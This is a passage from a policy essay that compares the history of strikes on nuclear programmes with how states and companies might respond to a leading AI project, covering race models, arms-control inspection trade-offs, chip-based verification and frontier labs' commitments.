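The best-documented case of restraint began under President Kennedy, who thought a nuclear-armed China would be intolerable. William Foster, the head of his arms control agency, recalled him wondering aloud whether an "anonymous airplane" could destroy the Chinese facilities. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, claimed in 1988 that this was only talk. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, used declassified documents to show that the idea went well beyond talk.

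In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed ways to force China to accept a ban on nuclear tests, including sabotage, a naval blockade, conventional air strikes and a tactical nuclear weapon used on a single target. But their acting chairman, Curtis LeMay, called overt force "unrealistic". China might break any promise it made under pressure, and an American attack without allies could well lead to retaliation and a wider war. LeMay thought Soviet support might determine whether the conflict escalated or China quickly surrendered.

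Bundy therefore raised the subject with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, in May 1963, but made no progress. A Pentagon official then drafted a plan that began with political persuasion and ended with joint American and Soviet air strikes. He thought the Soviet Union would agree only if the United States gave up or changed its plans for a NATO nuclear force. Kennedy was willing to consider this, but Secretary of State Dean Rusk objected that the allies were too deeply involved in the force for the United States to abandon it then.

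The idea of a deniable attack also came up. The National Security Archive's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) reproduces a diary entry about a White House meeting on 21 June 1963, including a passage about an "accidental drop" that the State Department's official history left out.

In July, Kennedy told his envoy Averell Harriman to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested. He said a nuclear-armed China would become "more restrained", since the countries without such weapons shouted the loudest.

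The planners then looked for other partners and methods. Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, proposed a commando raid. Kennedy asked whether aircraft carrying 300 to 500 men so far into China wouldn't be shot down. In December the Joint Chiefs finished a plan for a conventional air attack, but it needed so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack on the same targets.

Some officials preferred to reduce the effect of a Chinese bomb. One proposed helping India test a bomb before China did. Rusk rejected the proposal because it would encourage the spread of nuclear weapons, but he approved a propaganda campaign to make the Chinese bomb look late and unimpressive.

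Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, made the strongest case against attacking. He concluded in a 1963 study that a Chinese bomb would not change the military balance in Asia, because the United States could still do far more damage to China than China could do to it. According to the National Security Archive, a major State Department study that October described the bomb's military value to China as a deterrent against attack on its own territory. A National Security Council official who read Johnson's work told Bundy that, if Johnson was right, there was less reason to attack.

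Johnson's second study, in April 1964, examined the attack itself. He thought it would delay China's nuclear programme by perhaps four or five years. China would probably rebuild underground with better air defences, and it might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. American planners might also not know where all the targets were.

He was right to worry about the targets. *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (1963), a July intelligence estimate published by the State Department, reported substantial gaps in the intelligence. Analysts assumed that China would use plutonium, and they mistook a plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor. China was enriching uranium at Lanzhou, a plant they knew about but thought was years behind. An attack on Baotou alone would not have damaged the plant that supplied the uranium for China's first bomb.

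On 15 September 1964, President Johnson's senior advisers decided that a Chinese nuclear test was preferable to an unprovoked American attack, and he agreed. They kept the option of bombing the nuclear facilities if war with China broke out for another reason. They also approached the Soviet Union again about joint action, but Ambassador Dobrynin treated a Chinese bomb as inevitable. China tested its first bomb on 16 October, although the CIA had predicted in August that there would be no test before the end of the year.

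Burr and Richelson attribute the president's restraint mainly to his determination to avoid war with China. The coming election and the Soviet refusal probably mattered too. The episode also supports Mueller's point about beliefs. Kennedy expected China's programme to transform Asia, while Robert Johnson expected it to change rather little. China turned out to be a cautious nuclear power. Robert Johnson's argument would have been much harder to make if officials had expected permanent subjection, as a rival of a singleton might.

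### Israel's attacks on Iraq and Syria

Israel bombed Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad, in June 1981. France had supplied the reactor for peaceful purposes, and international inspectors monitored it. But Iraq had fought Israel in earlier wars, and Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that an Iraqi bomb would have led to another Holocaust. The operation was also fairly manageable, because Iraq's programme depended on one conspicuous building and Iraq was already fighting Iran, whose aircraft had slightly damaged the same reactor in 1980.

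The Syrian case shows that a state able to destroy a reactor may still choose not to. In 2007, Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb a reactor that Syria was building with North Korean help. Fuhrmann quotes Bush's memoir as saying the air force could have done it with "no sweat", but Bush declined because he expected a severe political reaction to an unannounced attack on a sovereign country. Israel, which felt far more threatened, bombed the reactor that September. Few foreign leaders condemned the raid. Syria bulldozed the site and didn't retaliate, which was easier because Israel didn't officially admit to the raid until 2018.

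Israel distrusted Algeria, which may also have wanted nuclear weapons, but did not attack its reactors. The two countries had never fought a major war against each other.

### The campaign against Iran

The campaign against Iran resembles the escalation that MAIM's proponents describe. It began with spying and covert sabotage. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand of Iran's uranium enrichment centrifuges at Natanz. Iran replaced them and later built many more. Assassins also killed several Iranian nuclear scientists.

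In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012), Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an open attack was less likely than the newspapers implied, because Iran and Israel had never fought each other directly and Iran had spread its programme over many sites, some of them possibly secret. They were right for more than a decade, but in 2024 Iran and Israel openly attacked each other's territory for the first time. In June 2025, Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites and killed more of its scientists. American bombers then struck Fordow and Natanz, and an American submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan.

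American officials disagreed about how much the attack had achieved. President Trump said the sites were obliterated. An early military intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's nuclear program at months, and the Pentagon later said one to two years. The head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within months. His inspectors could no longer verify the location of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. A copy of an AI model's weights would pose the same kind of problem, because it too would be valuable and small enough to move before an attack.

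Some American commentators drew an optimistic lesson from the strikes on Iran. The strategist Matthew Kroenig wrote that governments must now expect a secret weapons programme to bring a devastating confrontation with the Pentagon. The Hill's *Trump's bombs won't solve the nuclear proliferation problem* disputes his argument. The threat may deter some governments, but others may decide to hide their programmes better or finish the bomb before anyone can attack. The strikes didn't end the confrontation with Iran, since the United States and Israel were at war with it again by the end of February 2026.

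### Attacks that governments called off

Several other governments considered attacks and didn't carry them out.

| Threatened state | Programme | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt | Israel, 1967 | Egypt planned to destroy the Dimona reactor, but Israel struck first and won the war in six days |
| Soviet Union | China, 1969 | Moscow threatened China's nuclear facilities during a border conflict, then opened talks |
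| Soviet Union | South Africa, 1970s | Moscow asked Washington for help with an attack and didn't get it |
| India | Pakistan, 1982 to 1987 | India sought a joint attack with Israel; Indira Gandhi approved a plan, but the raid was called off at the last minute |
| United States | North Korea, 1994 | Washington prepared to risk war, then reached a deal that froze the programme for some years |

The Soviet Union threatened China even though China already had nuclear weapons. Burr and Richelson leave open whether Moscow meant it. Six years earlier, Washington had sought Moscow's help against China's nuclear program, but Moscow had shown no interest.

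The Indian case ended in a promise similar to the one Mazarr proposes for AI. Pakistan had also considered attacking India's nuclear installations. In 1988 the two governments agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they have exchanged lists of those facilities every January since 1992. They remained enemies and fought again in 1999, but neither attacked the listed sites. The agreement may have helped, though by then both had reason to fear nuclear retaliation.

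### What the statistics add

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) compiled the known cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear programme or seriously considered doing so. They then tested which conditions made this more likely, and three stood out: a history of violent conflict between the two countries, a highly authoritarian government in the country building the bomb, and conflicting foreign policy interests.

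The estimated effect of past violence was 2.845, nearly three times its standard error of 1.006, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But the size of the effect is very uncertain, with a 95% range from about 0.9 to 4.8. Other researchers reran the original data and code in 2020 and got the same result, which confirms the calculation but not the judgments about which cases to include.

In an earlier version of the paper, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009) reported that the prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation didn't seem to deter states from attacking. This is hard to reconcile with the individual cases. Fuhrmann himself says that the likely military consequences helped keep the United States from bombing China and North Korea, and that India feared condemnation.

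This may be partly because the data include attacks that governments only considered. Fear of retaliation often seems to take effect after a government has drawn up its plans. Counting Kennedy's deliberations as an instance of targeting therefore makes it hard to detect what eventually stopped the attack. For AI, this suggests that rivals would plan many more attacks than they carried out.

There were also few strikes. By 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps had counted only two in peacetime, both by Israel. Most of the others took place during wars that had already begun, much like Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres.

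Another study covered armed conflict in general. According to the Rising Powers Initiative, a state's risk of being attacked rises as it gets closer to having nuclear weapons, then drops sharply once it has them, though not below the risk for states that never tried to build them. If AI followed the same pattern, the leading project would be in most danger just before it succeeded. However, a state close to the bomb and its enemies usually know roughly how much work remains, which may be less clear to an AI project and its rivals.

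### Whether attacks delay a programme or drive it underground

Attacks can slow a programme down, but during the Second World War the Allies had to attack Germany's nuclear project repeatedly, even though it had one obvious target. They believed the project depended on heavy water from a single plant in occupied Norway. British commandos failed to reach the plant in 1942. Norwegian saboteurs and Allied bombers later damaged it, and a bombing raid in November 1943 set production back by a few months. When Germany tried to move the remaining heavy water in 1944, saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it.

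The effect of the Osirak raid is more controversial. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* that Iraq had meant to use the reactor to gain expertise, not to make plutonium for bombs. The attack led Iraq to begin a far more determined programme, and by the 1991 Gulf War it was on the threshold of a weapon. Iraq had also learned to hide its work, and American aircraft missed some facilities in 1991 because American officials did not know they existed.

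Fuhrmann judges the overall record more favourably and says that past attacks did delay some programmes. The raid on Osirak also had an indirect benefit, because France refused to help Iraq's nuclear programme afterwards. Both views can be right, since an attack can destroy years of work and still make the victim try harder. Whether an attack was worthwhile depends on what the attacker does with the extra time.

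Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the target's nuclear program is. A country with only a research reactor may decide that starting again is too expensive, but one that has mastered every stage of production can rebuild quickly and has a stronger reason to after being attacked. This hypothesis rests on very few cases, but it is discouraging for anyone who wants to sabotage a leading AI company, which already has the expertise to rebuild and whose government would have strong reason to help.

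### Strong states attacked weak ones

Ten countries are known to have built nuclear weapons, and no foreign state bombed their programmes before they succeeded. Foreign states did bomb the programmes of Germany, Iraq, Iran and Syria, none of which had built a weapon by the end of 2025. This does not prove that bombing works, because attackers chose countries that they could hit without risking disaster, and Germany and Iraq also lost wars.

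The attackers were mostly ahead of their targets in nuclear development. Israel, which has never officially acknowledged having nuclear weapons, was protecting its position as the only nuclear power in the Middle East when it bombed Iraq and Syria. This fits Burdette and Demelash's view of monopolies, but the United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the 1940s, which shows that a state with a nuclear monopoly may hold back when the target is a great power.

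MAIM's critics worry about the reverse case, in which China, the follower, attacks the United States, the leader. No state has ever attacked a superpower to stop it from building a decisive weapon. The nearest precedents are Egypt's plans to attack Dimona and the missiles that Iraq fired at the same reactor during the Gulf War, which missed, but neither country was facing a superpower's project in peacetime.

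That record is too short to prove much. Only four episodes involved hostile great powers: the Soviet Union watching the United States develop the bomb, the United States watching the Soviet Union, and each of them watching China. If the chance of an attack had been 20% in each episode, and the episodes were independent, there would still have been a 41% chance of seeing no attack. The record makes an attack on a superpower look unlikely, but the chance could still be high enough to alarm any government.

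### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The atomic bomb did not give the United States lasting dominance. Its monopoly ended after four years, and Fuhrmann cites research on more than 200 military threats between 1918 and 2001 which found that nuclear-armed states were no better than others at blackmailing their adversaries. Governments that tolerated a rival's bomb accepted a serious danger, but they could usually expect to survive and build their own. A government that expected a rival's singleton to be permanent would have much more to lose by waiting, so it may be more tempted to attack than nuclear history suggests.

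Nuclear programmes are also easier to detect than AI projects. They need uranium, reactors or enrichment plants, and eventually a test. When China tested its first bomb, 11 of the 13 American stations able to detect the electromagnetic pulse did so, and aircraft collected debris that revealed the fuel. Algorithms leave no such evidence. American intelligence still misjudged when the Soviet Union would have a bomb, and it misjudged both the timing and the fuel of China's, so rivals should not be very confident about judging an AI project.

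Civilian and military work are also harder to tell apart in AI than in nuclear technology. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe contrast nuclear technology, whose visible infrastructure serves a narrow range of purposes, with AI, which has spread through the whole economy. The difference is one of degree, because a reactor's purpose can also be unclear. India used a Canadian research reactor to prepare its first nuclear test, and Israel bombed Osirak even though inspectors were monitoring it. But a country has only a few reactors to watch, and most of its businesses don't depend on them. A strike on a large data centre might interrupt banks and hospitals that have nothing to do with the race.

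Governments ran the nuclear weapons programmes, whereas private companies run most of the leading AI projects, so a foreign government can't be sure that Washington controls what those companies build. Rivals also have a reason to leave the leading AI companies alone that no nuclear programme gave them. Companies all over the world pay to use the leaders' AI, and competitors learn from what they sell. That reason becomes weaker when a company keeps its most powerful model for selected partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

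## Whether openness would reassure rivals

DanArmak's 2009 prediction depended on the claim that, with so much at stake, any group would consider any other group's project too secretive to trust. On this view, a project that most people found open enough would be so open that no separate groups remained. If this is right, a leading project can't reassure its rivals by being open without ceasing to be a separate project.

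*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) divides openness into several kinds, which a developer can largely choose separately, whereas the claim treats it as a single quantity. The extreme case is a laboratory with cameras and microphones that are always on, where outsiders can listen to research meetings and even join in. DanArmak's project without separate groups would look much like this, but a project can reveal something useful while being much less open.

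### What each kind of openness gives a rival

| What the project reveals | How this could reassure a rival | What a hostile rival could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Its aims and who governs it | The rival learns who would control the AI, and for whose benefit | Little, apart from learning whom to pressure |
| Its safety methods | The rival has less reason to fear an AI that nobody controls | Little, unless the methods give away the model's design |
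| Its capabilities and expected progress | The rival may learn that the project is not yet dangerous | Decide which project to attack, and when |
| Its algorithms, code and model weights | The rival can keep up | Build the same AI, perhaps with fewer precautions |

Bostrom favours openness about aims and governance because competitors have less reason to work against a group if they can see that they would still gain from its success. Shared ownership and joint research would help for the same reason. But a group can easily lie about its aims, so a rival will learn more from arrangements it can check, such as who has authority to change the AI's instructions.

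Openness about safety methods is the least controversial kind. Developers constantly test how well their AI performs, so they can't easily fool themselves about its abilities. They get much less feedback about whether it is safe, and Bostrom thinks outside experts could correct their optimism. Outside review matters to a rival that trusts the leader's intentions but not its competence. But outsiders can't judge a safety method very well without studying the model it is used on, and giving them that access starts to reveal the project's technology.

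Openness about capabilities is riskier. Bostrom points out that it would show a government when and where to intervene if it wanted to control advanced AI. He was discussing nationalisation, but a foreign government could use the same information to plan sabotage. Proof of progress might also weaken the case for restraint. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) presents a model in which states are more inclined to race when they are sure superintelligence is possible. Moderate uncertainty makes a mutual pause rational under a wider range of conditions, because neither side knows whether there is anything to win.

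Publishing the technology itself does the most to prevent a singleton, because it removes much of the leader's advantage. Bostrom's main objection is that it also removes the leader's freedom to be careful. Suppose the AI works but needs six more months of safety work. A leader with a year's advantage can do that work, but one whose competitors have the same code may lose the race to someone less careful. Using safety measures that slow the AI down carries the same risk.

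If algorithms were free, computing power would matter more, and whoever owned the most chips would benefit most. A Chinese government short of advanced chips might therefore be less reassured by an American company's published code than the company expected. And if the company could stop publishing whenever it liked, its openness today would not guarantee that it would later share an AI capable of becoming a singleton.

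DanArmak's claim is roughly right about technology, because a project that shares all of its technology gives up most of its lead. The claim is much weaker for aims and safety methods, which a project can reveal while remaining separate. But rivals would still want to check what the project told them.

### Why inspection frightens the inspected

Two states could often save money by agreeing not to arm, but such agreements are rare. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) find the usual explanation, that each state expects the other to cheat, incomplete. A state can prove that it isn't cheating by letting inspectors go wherever they like, but the inspectors may also learn where a base is vulnerable, how good the permitted weapons are, or how to find the country's leader.

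A deal therefore has to provide for inspection that reveals enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state gains 50 if it arms in secret and loses 30 if inspectors catch it. The inspectors need at least a 62.5% chance of catching it to remove the incentive to cheat. Suppose also that each 10 percentage points of detection gives the inspecting side military information worth 4, and that it will attack once the information is worth more than 20. The inspected state can then safely allow at most a 50% chance of detection, which is too low for a deal. If the inspectors had an instrument that revealed half as much military information for the same chance of detection, the state could safely allow any level of detection, and a deal would be possible.

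Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections revealed only whether each side was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. With good enough inspections, cheating would leave neither side worse off militarily than if there were no agreement, so both might as well try to save the cost of arming.

Iraq shows what can happen when the trade-off is severe. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had reportedly used earlier inspections to contact plotters. Nearly all the visits Iraq obstructed involved that office, his palaces or similar sites. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he had weapons to hide. Coe and Vaynman believe that sufficiently intrusive inspections would have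 satisfied the United States and prevented the 2003 war, but Saddam had good reason to think such inspections might get him killed.

A state may also want to hide its weakness. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships, which spies could easily watch during the years it took to build them. They reached no such agreement on armies or aircraft, partly because factories could switch quickly from civilian to military aircraft. Inspectors could have checked for violations, but the British government feared they would reveal what one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". France might then have stopped believing in Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. An AI company that had exaggerated its progress in public would have a similar reason to keep inspectors out.

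Inspections have to be most intrusive when the forbidden activity is small, quick, spread over many sites or similar to civilian work. AI training is large, but it can be spread over many sites, and it uses the same chips as commercial services. Inspectors might also see customers' data or military work, and an inspector with access to the model weights could steal the model the agreement was meant to control.

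Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. Inspection has worked before under those conditions. But that description fits a secret government laboratory much better than a company like Anthropic, which sells a commercial model and also uses it to build the next one.

### The Baruch Plan

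In 1946 the United States had the only atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union was secretly working to build its own. A group of advisers working under Dean Acheson, then a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who ran a government power company, concluded that inspectors alone could not stop countries from diverting material from their own nuclear plants. They proposed that an international authority control the world's uranium and run the dangerous plants itself. Inspectors would then have a simpler job, because any such plant under national control would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose.

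The financier Bernard Baruch presented an amended version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He added that no great power should be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had only after the control system was working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. They would work out the details of control separately.

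Each proposal required the other side to take the first serious risk. Baruch's plan would have made the Soviet Union give up its own programme and let foreigners survey its uranium while the United States still had bombs. The survey would also have weakened the secrecy that was one of the Soviet Union's main defences against American bombers. Gromyko's plan would have made the United States destroy its bombs without any reliable way to detect the bomb programme the Soviet Union was already running.

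The UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan could not work without Soviet consent, and the negotiations eventually failed. They might have failed even with a better timetable. Stalin had made the bomb an urgent priority in August 1945 and may never have intended to give it up, while the United States tested two more bombs in the Pacific during the negotiations. The same trade-off remained in 1951, when the CIA warned in a report cited by Coe and Vaynman that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but would expose more American secrets.

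The order of concessions would be at least as hard to settle for AI. If the leader agreed to delete a dangerous model, nobody could be sure it had deleted every copy. If it let inspectors in before its rival did, the rival might learn enough to overtake it. The two sides could exchange small concessions, for instance by each opening one data centre at a time, so that neither reveals much more than the other. Chips are also more promising to trade than models, because a country can't hide a copy of a chip on a disk.

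### When knowing the score makes a race more dangerous

Rivals learn about each other without any treaty, for instance from published test results. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that this knowledge could make an AI disaster more likely, even though one might expect it to calm them.

"Racing to the Precipice" models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team also has some enmity, e, towards the others. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and when e is 0, it considers a rival's success as good as its own.

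If everyone's capability is public, the leader looks at its lead over the second team, Δ, and chooses

safety = Δ / e,

up to a maximum of 1. With e at 1 and a lead of 0.2, it takes so few precautions that it has an 80% chance of causing a disaster. Any more caution would tempt the second team to cut corners and overtake it. A leader that didn't know how close the second team was would have less reason to go so far.

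Their formulas give the following chances of disaster with two teams.

| Enmity and range of capability | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The danger here is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. But in the last row, where the teams are less hostile and cutting corners matters more than skill, publishing every team's capability is safer than having each team know only its own. Lower enmity also reduces the danger whenever the teams have any information about capability. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that secrecy can make trust harder to build, which might raise the enmity that the model takes as given.

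The result depends on the strong assumptions that the team with the best score always wins, however small its lead, and that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, relaxed both. In their model, a small lead improves a team's chances of winning but doesn't guarantee it, and a parameter called decisiveness determines how much the lead helps. When decisiveness is low, skimping on safety gains a team very little.

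Public information may make teams race harder if it shows they are close, and compete less if it shows they are far apart. The push to race harder is the stronger effect only when the race is highly decisive. Otherwise, public information is often safer than private information. Emery and colleagues also found that the race becomes more dangerous if the loser's AI can cause a disaster. This is partly because the loser tends to be the weaker team, which takes more risks, and partly because each team leaves some of the safety work to the other.

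The disagreement matters most when a lead could compound. If a few weeks' advantage could become permanent, the race resembles the one Armstrong and colleagues describe, and revealing a narrow lead is dangerous. If AI progress remains uneven and uncertain, the race is more like the one Emery and colleagues describe. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) adds a reason for caution. Participants who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, so telling a rival that it is losing may not persuade it to give up.

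In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms that face a high enough risk of a shared disaster want to stop if and only if their rivals stop. When they can't monitor one another well, they end up in a war of attrition, each continuing in the hope that the others will stop first. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports Fudenberg and Koh's similar finding that hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. None of these models includes the option of attacking a rival. They suggest that publishing a ranking of the competitors is risky during a race, but that reliable proof of restraint is valuable to anyone trying to end one.

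### What inspectors could check in an AI project

The 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles is an encouraging precedent, because its negotiators found a way around the trade-off. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept them at its own sites. The final inspections were narrower. For example, American negotiators devised a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Some cheating remained possible, but both sides accepted the risk.

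Researchers would like something similar for AI. The simplest proposals begin with chips, because only a few factories make the advanced ones. Governments could register every chip when it leaves the factory, and inspectors could later check a random sample. If a company had secretly diverted 1% of its registered chips, inspectors who checked 300 of them would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing or misused. The sample would not include smuggled chips, or any sold before the register began.

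A chip could also help prove its location. A trusted server sends it a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server sending its message must have come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away but can't make it seem closer. The method fails if the owner extracts the key and puts it in another machine.

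Finding out what the chips are doing is much harder. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally store a digital fingerprint of the model they are training. The fingerprint reveals almost nothing about the model but changes if the model does. The owner would keep a record of the training, and inspectors would repeat a small part of the training to see whether the fingerprints matched. They could do this inside the owner's building, on a machine both sides trusted, which could report only whether the owner had passed.

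| Check | What it would show | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registers and counts | How much computing power a project has | Possible now, with gaps for smuggled and older chips |
| Satellite images and power meters | Where large data centres are and how hard they are working | In use or easy to install |
| Location checks by signal delay | Roughly where a chip is | Possible in software, but not yet secure against a determined state |
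| Signed reports from chips | Which software is running | On sale, but researchers with physical access have extracted keys from comparable processors |
| Repeating part of a training run | Whether the owner described its training honestly | Still research, especially for the largest models |
| Chips that enforce an agreement | Whether a forbidden run could start at all | Still research |

The checks that work today mostly measure computing power. Checks that would show a project's purpose without revealing the model are the least developed. They would have to withstand tampering by a government that owned the building, employed the engineers and had months to look for a weakness. Jointly made processors of the kind Aarne and Petrie describe might eventually meet that standard.

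Better algorithms would make inspection harder. If a dangerous training run needed 100,000 chips today and 10,000 in a few years, inspectors would have to watch many smaller sites, most of them doing ordinary business. This would worsen Coe and Vaynman's trade-off. Interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers could reveal some of what monitoring equipment does not detect, though they would work better in a country where people can safely criticise the government.

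A neutral body could do the checks and tell each side only whether the other had complied. Both sides would have to trust it to report violations and to keep spies out, and the inspectors in Iraq failed to keep spies out. Some AI companies now let in outside evaluators, who face a milder version of the same problem.

### When secrecy provokes an attack, and when disclosure does

Secrecy is most dangerous for a project that is less threatening than it looks. In the earlier intervention model, a rival attacks when q × h × s × L is greater than C. Suppose a company is building an ordinary commercial service with only a 10% chance of bringing dominance, but its rival sees the chips arriving, gets no explanation and assumes 40%. With the other numbers as in the first example, the rival expects an attack to avert a loss of 10, which is greater than C, at 5. If inspectors could prove the true figure,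 the expected loss averted would fall to 2.5, and the rival would have no reason to attack.

A refusal is even worse if the rival takes it as an admission of guilt, as American officials did with Iraq and as Hendrycks and Khoja would be inclined to do with AI.

Disclosure is most dangerous for a project that is close to success and that others could still disable. Suppose a rival counts its own ruin as a loss of 100 and the harm it would suffer from launching an attack as a loss of 5. It puts the chance that the project achieves dominance at 40% and the chance that dominance would ruin it at 50%, but it knows so little about the project that an attack has only a 20% chance of working. Attacking would avert an expected loss of 4, which is too little to justify it. The project then discloses its aims and operations. The rival is partly reassured and lowers the chance of ruin to 30%, but it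 also learns which buildings matter, which raises the chance of a successful attack to 50%. Attacking would now avert an expected loss of 6, so the rival has reason to attack even though it trusts the project more.

If the leader had shown its aims and safety work without identifying the buildings, the figure would have been 2.4. This is the best case for partial openness, but it assumes the rival will accept evidence of the leader's intentions without demanding to see the machines.

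## How companies and governments have treated AI leaders so far

Companies and governments have been reacting to leading AI projects for more than a decade, though never to one that most of them thought was about to make its owner too powerful to challenge. Their reactions are still better evidence than a thought experiment, at least about milder responses such as founding a competitor, suing, withholding chips, copying and talking.

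### OpenAI as an answer to Google

In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if so, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind, the best-known laboratory aiming at AGI, in 2014. In December 2015 Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit, with pledges of $1 billion. According to the University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, OpenAI committed to developing AGI safely and openly, for the benefit of all humanity. The founders had chosen the last option on DanArmak's list, a rival project open to all.

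In September 2017, less than two years after OpenAI was founded, co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman objected to Musk's demand for control of it. Writing for both of them, Sutskever told Musk in an email that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might create one, but said that control of OpenAI would let Musk become a dictator if he chose. The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI.

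OpenAI didn't stay open either. Sutskever had written in January 2016 that as they got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open", and Musk had agreed.

Private emails are good evidence of what the senders feared, since they weren't trying to impress the public. The emails are weaker evidence of what rivals do in an emergency, because DeepMind had no AGI in 2015 and starting a competitor exposed nobody to retaliation.

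Musk owned a competing AI company, xAI, by the time he sued OpenAI. He had put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years, and he accused Altman and Brockman of betraying its charitable purpose for money. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that he sought $150 billion in damages for a charitable trust and asked the court to unwind the company's for-profit structure. Losing that structure would have made it much harder for OpenAI to raise the money that frontier AI requires, so whatever Musk's motives, a competitor was asking a court to seriously damage a leading project.

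The trial began in Oakland on 28 April 2026 and lasted three weeks. The jury deliberated for two hours and found that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict was only advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims. The case put the founders' fears on the public record, but WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* points out that the outcome sidestepped whether OpenAI had abandoned its founding mission.

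### Promises to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI made an unusual promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

It is unclear whether the promise still stands. OpenAI claims to honour its founding commitments, but it doesn't seem to have explained how it would apply this one now that it has investors, a large business and several close competitors. No outside body enforces the promise, and OpenAI would decide for itself whether the other project was close enough and safe enough.

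No company is known to have stood aside for another on these terms, and the wording helps explain why. A company that thinks it is winning sees nobody to assist, and one that is losing can easily persuade itself that the leader is too careless to deserve help. The closest case was in November 2023, when OpenAI's board discussed a merger with Anthropic just after dismissing Altman. Sutskever later testified in the Musk case that Anthropic would have taken over the leadership. The talks failed, and they had begun because of a crisis in OpenAI's management, not because anyone conceded that Anthropic was about to succeed.

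Anthropic had made a different promise, to pause its own development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that under the new policy, the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The rule is understandable, because a company that stops while its competitors continue may only hand the lead to someone less careful. But suppose three companies adopt it and are within a few months of one another. None has a significant lead, so none pauses, even if all three think their safeguards are inadequate. Oddly, competitors also release Anthropic from its promise by catching up with it. In the terms of Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, Anthropic is saying that it will hold back only when it can safely be wrong about whether the others will too.

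### Chip controls as intervention short of force

The United States has interfered with a rival's AI industry since October 2022, when it first restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Here the leader is holding back the follower, which fits Burdette and Demelash's view that the leader is more likely to act.

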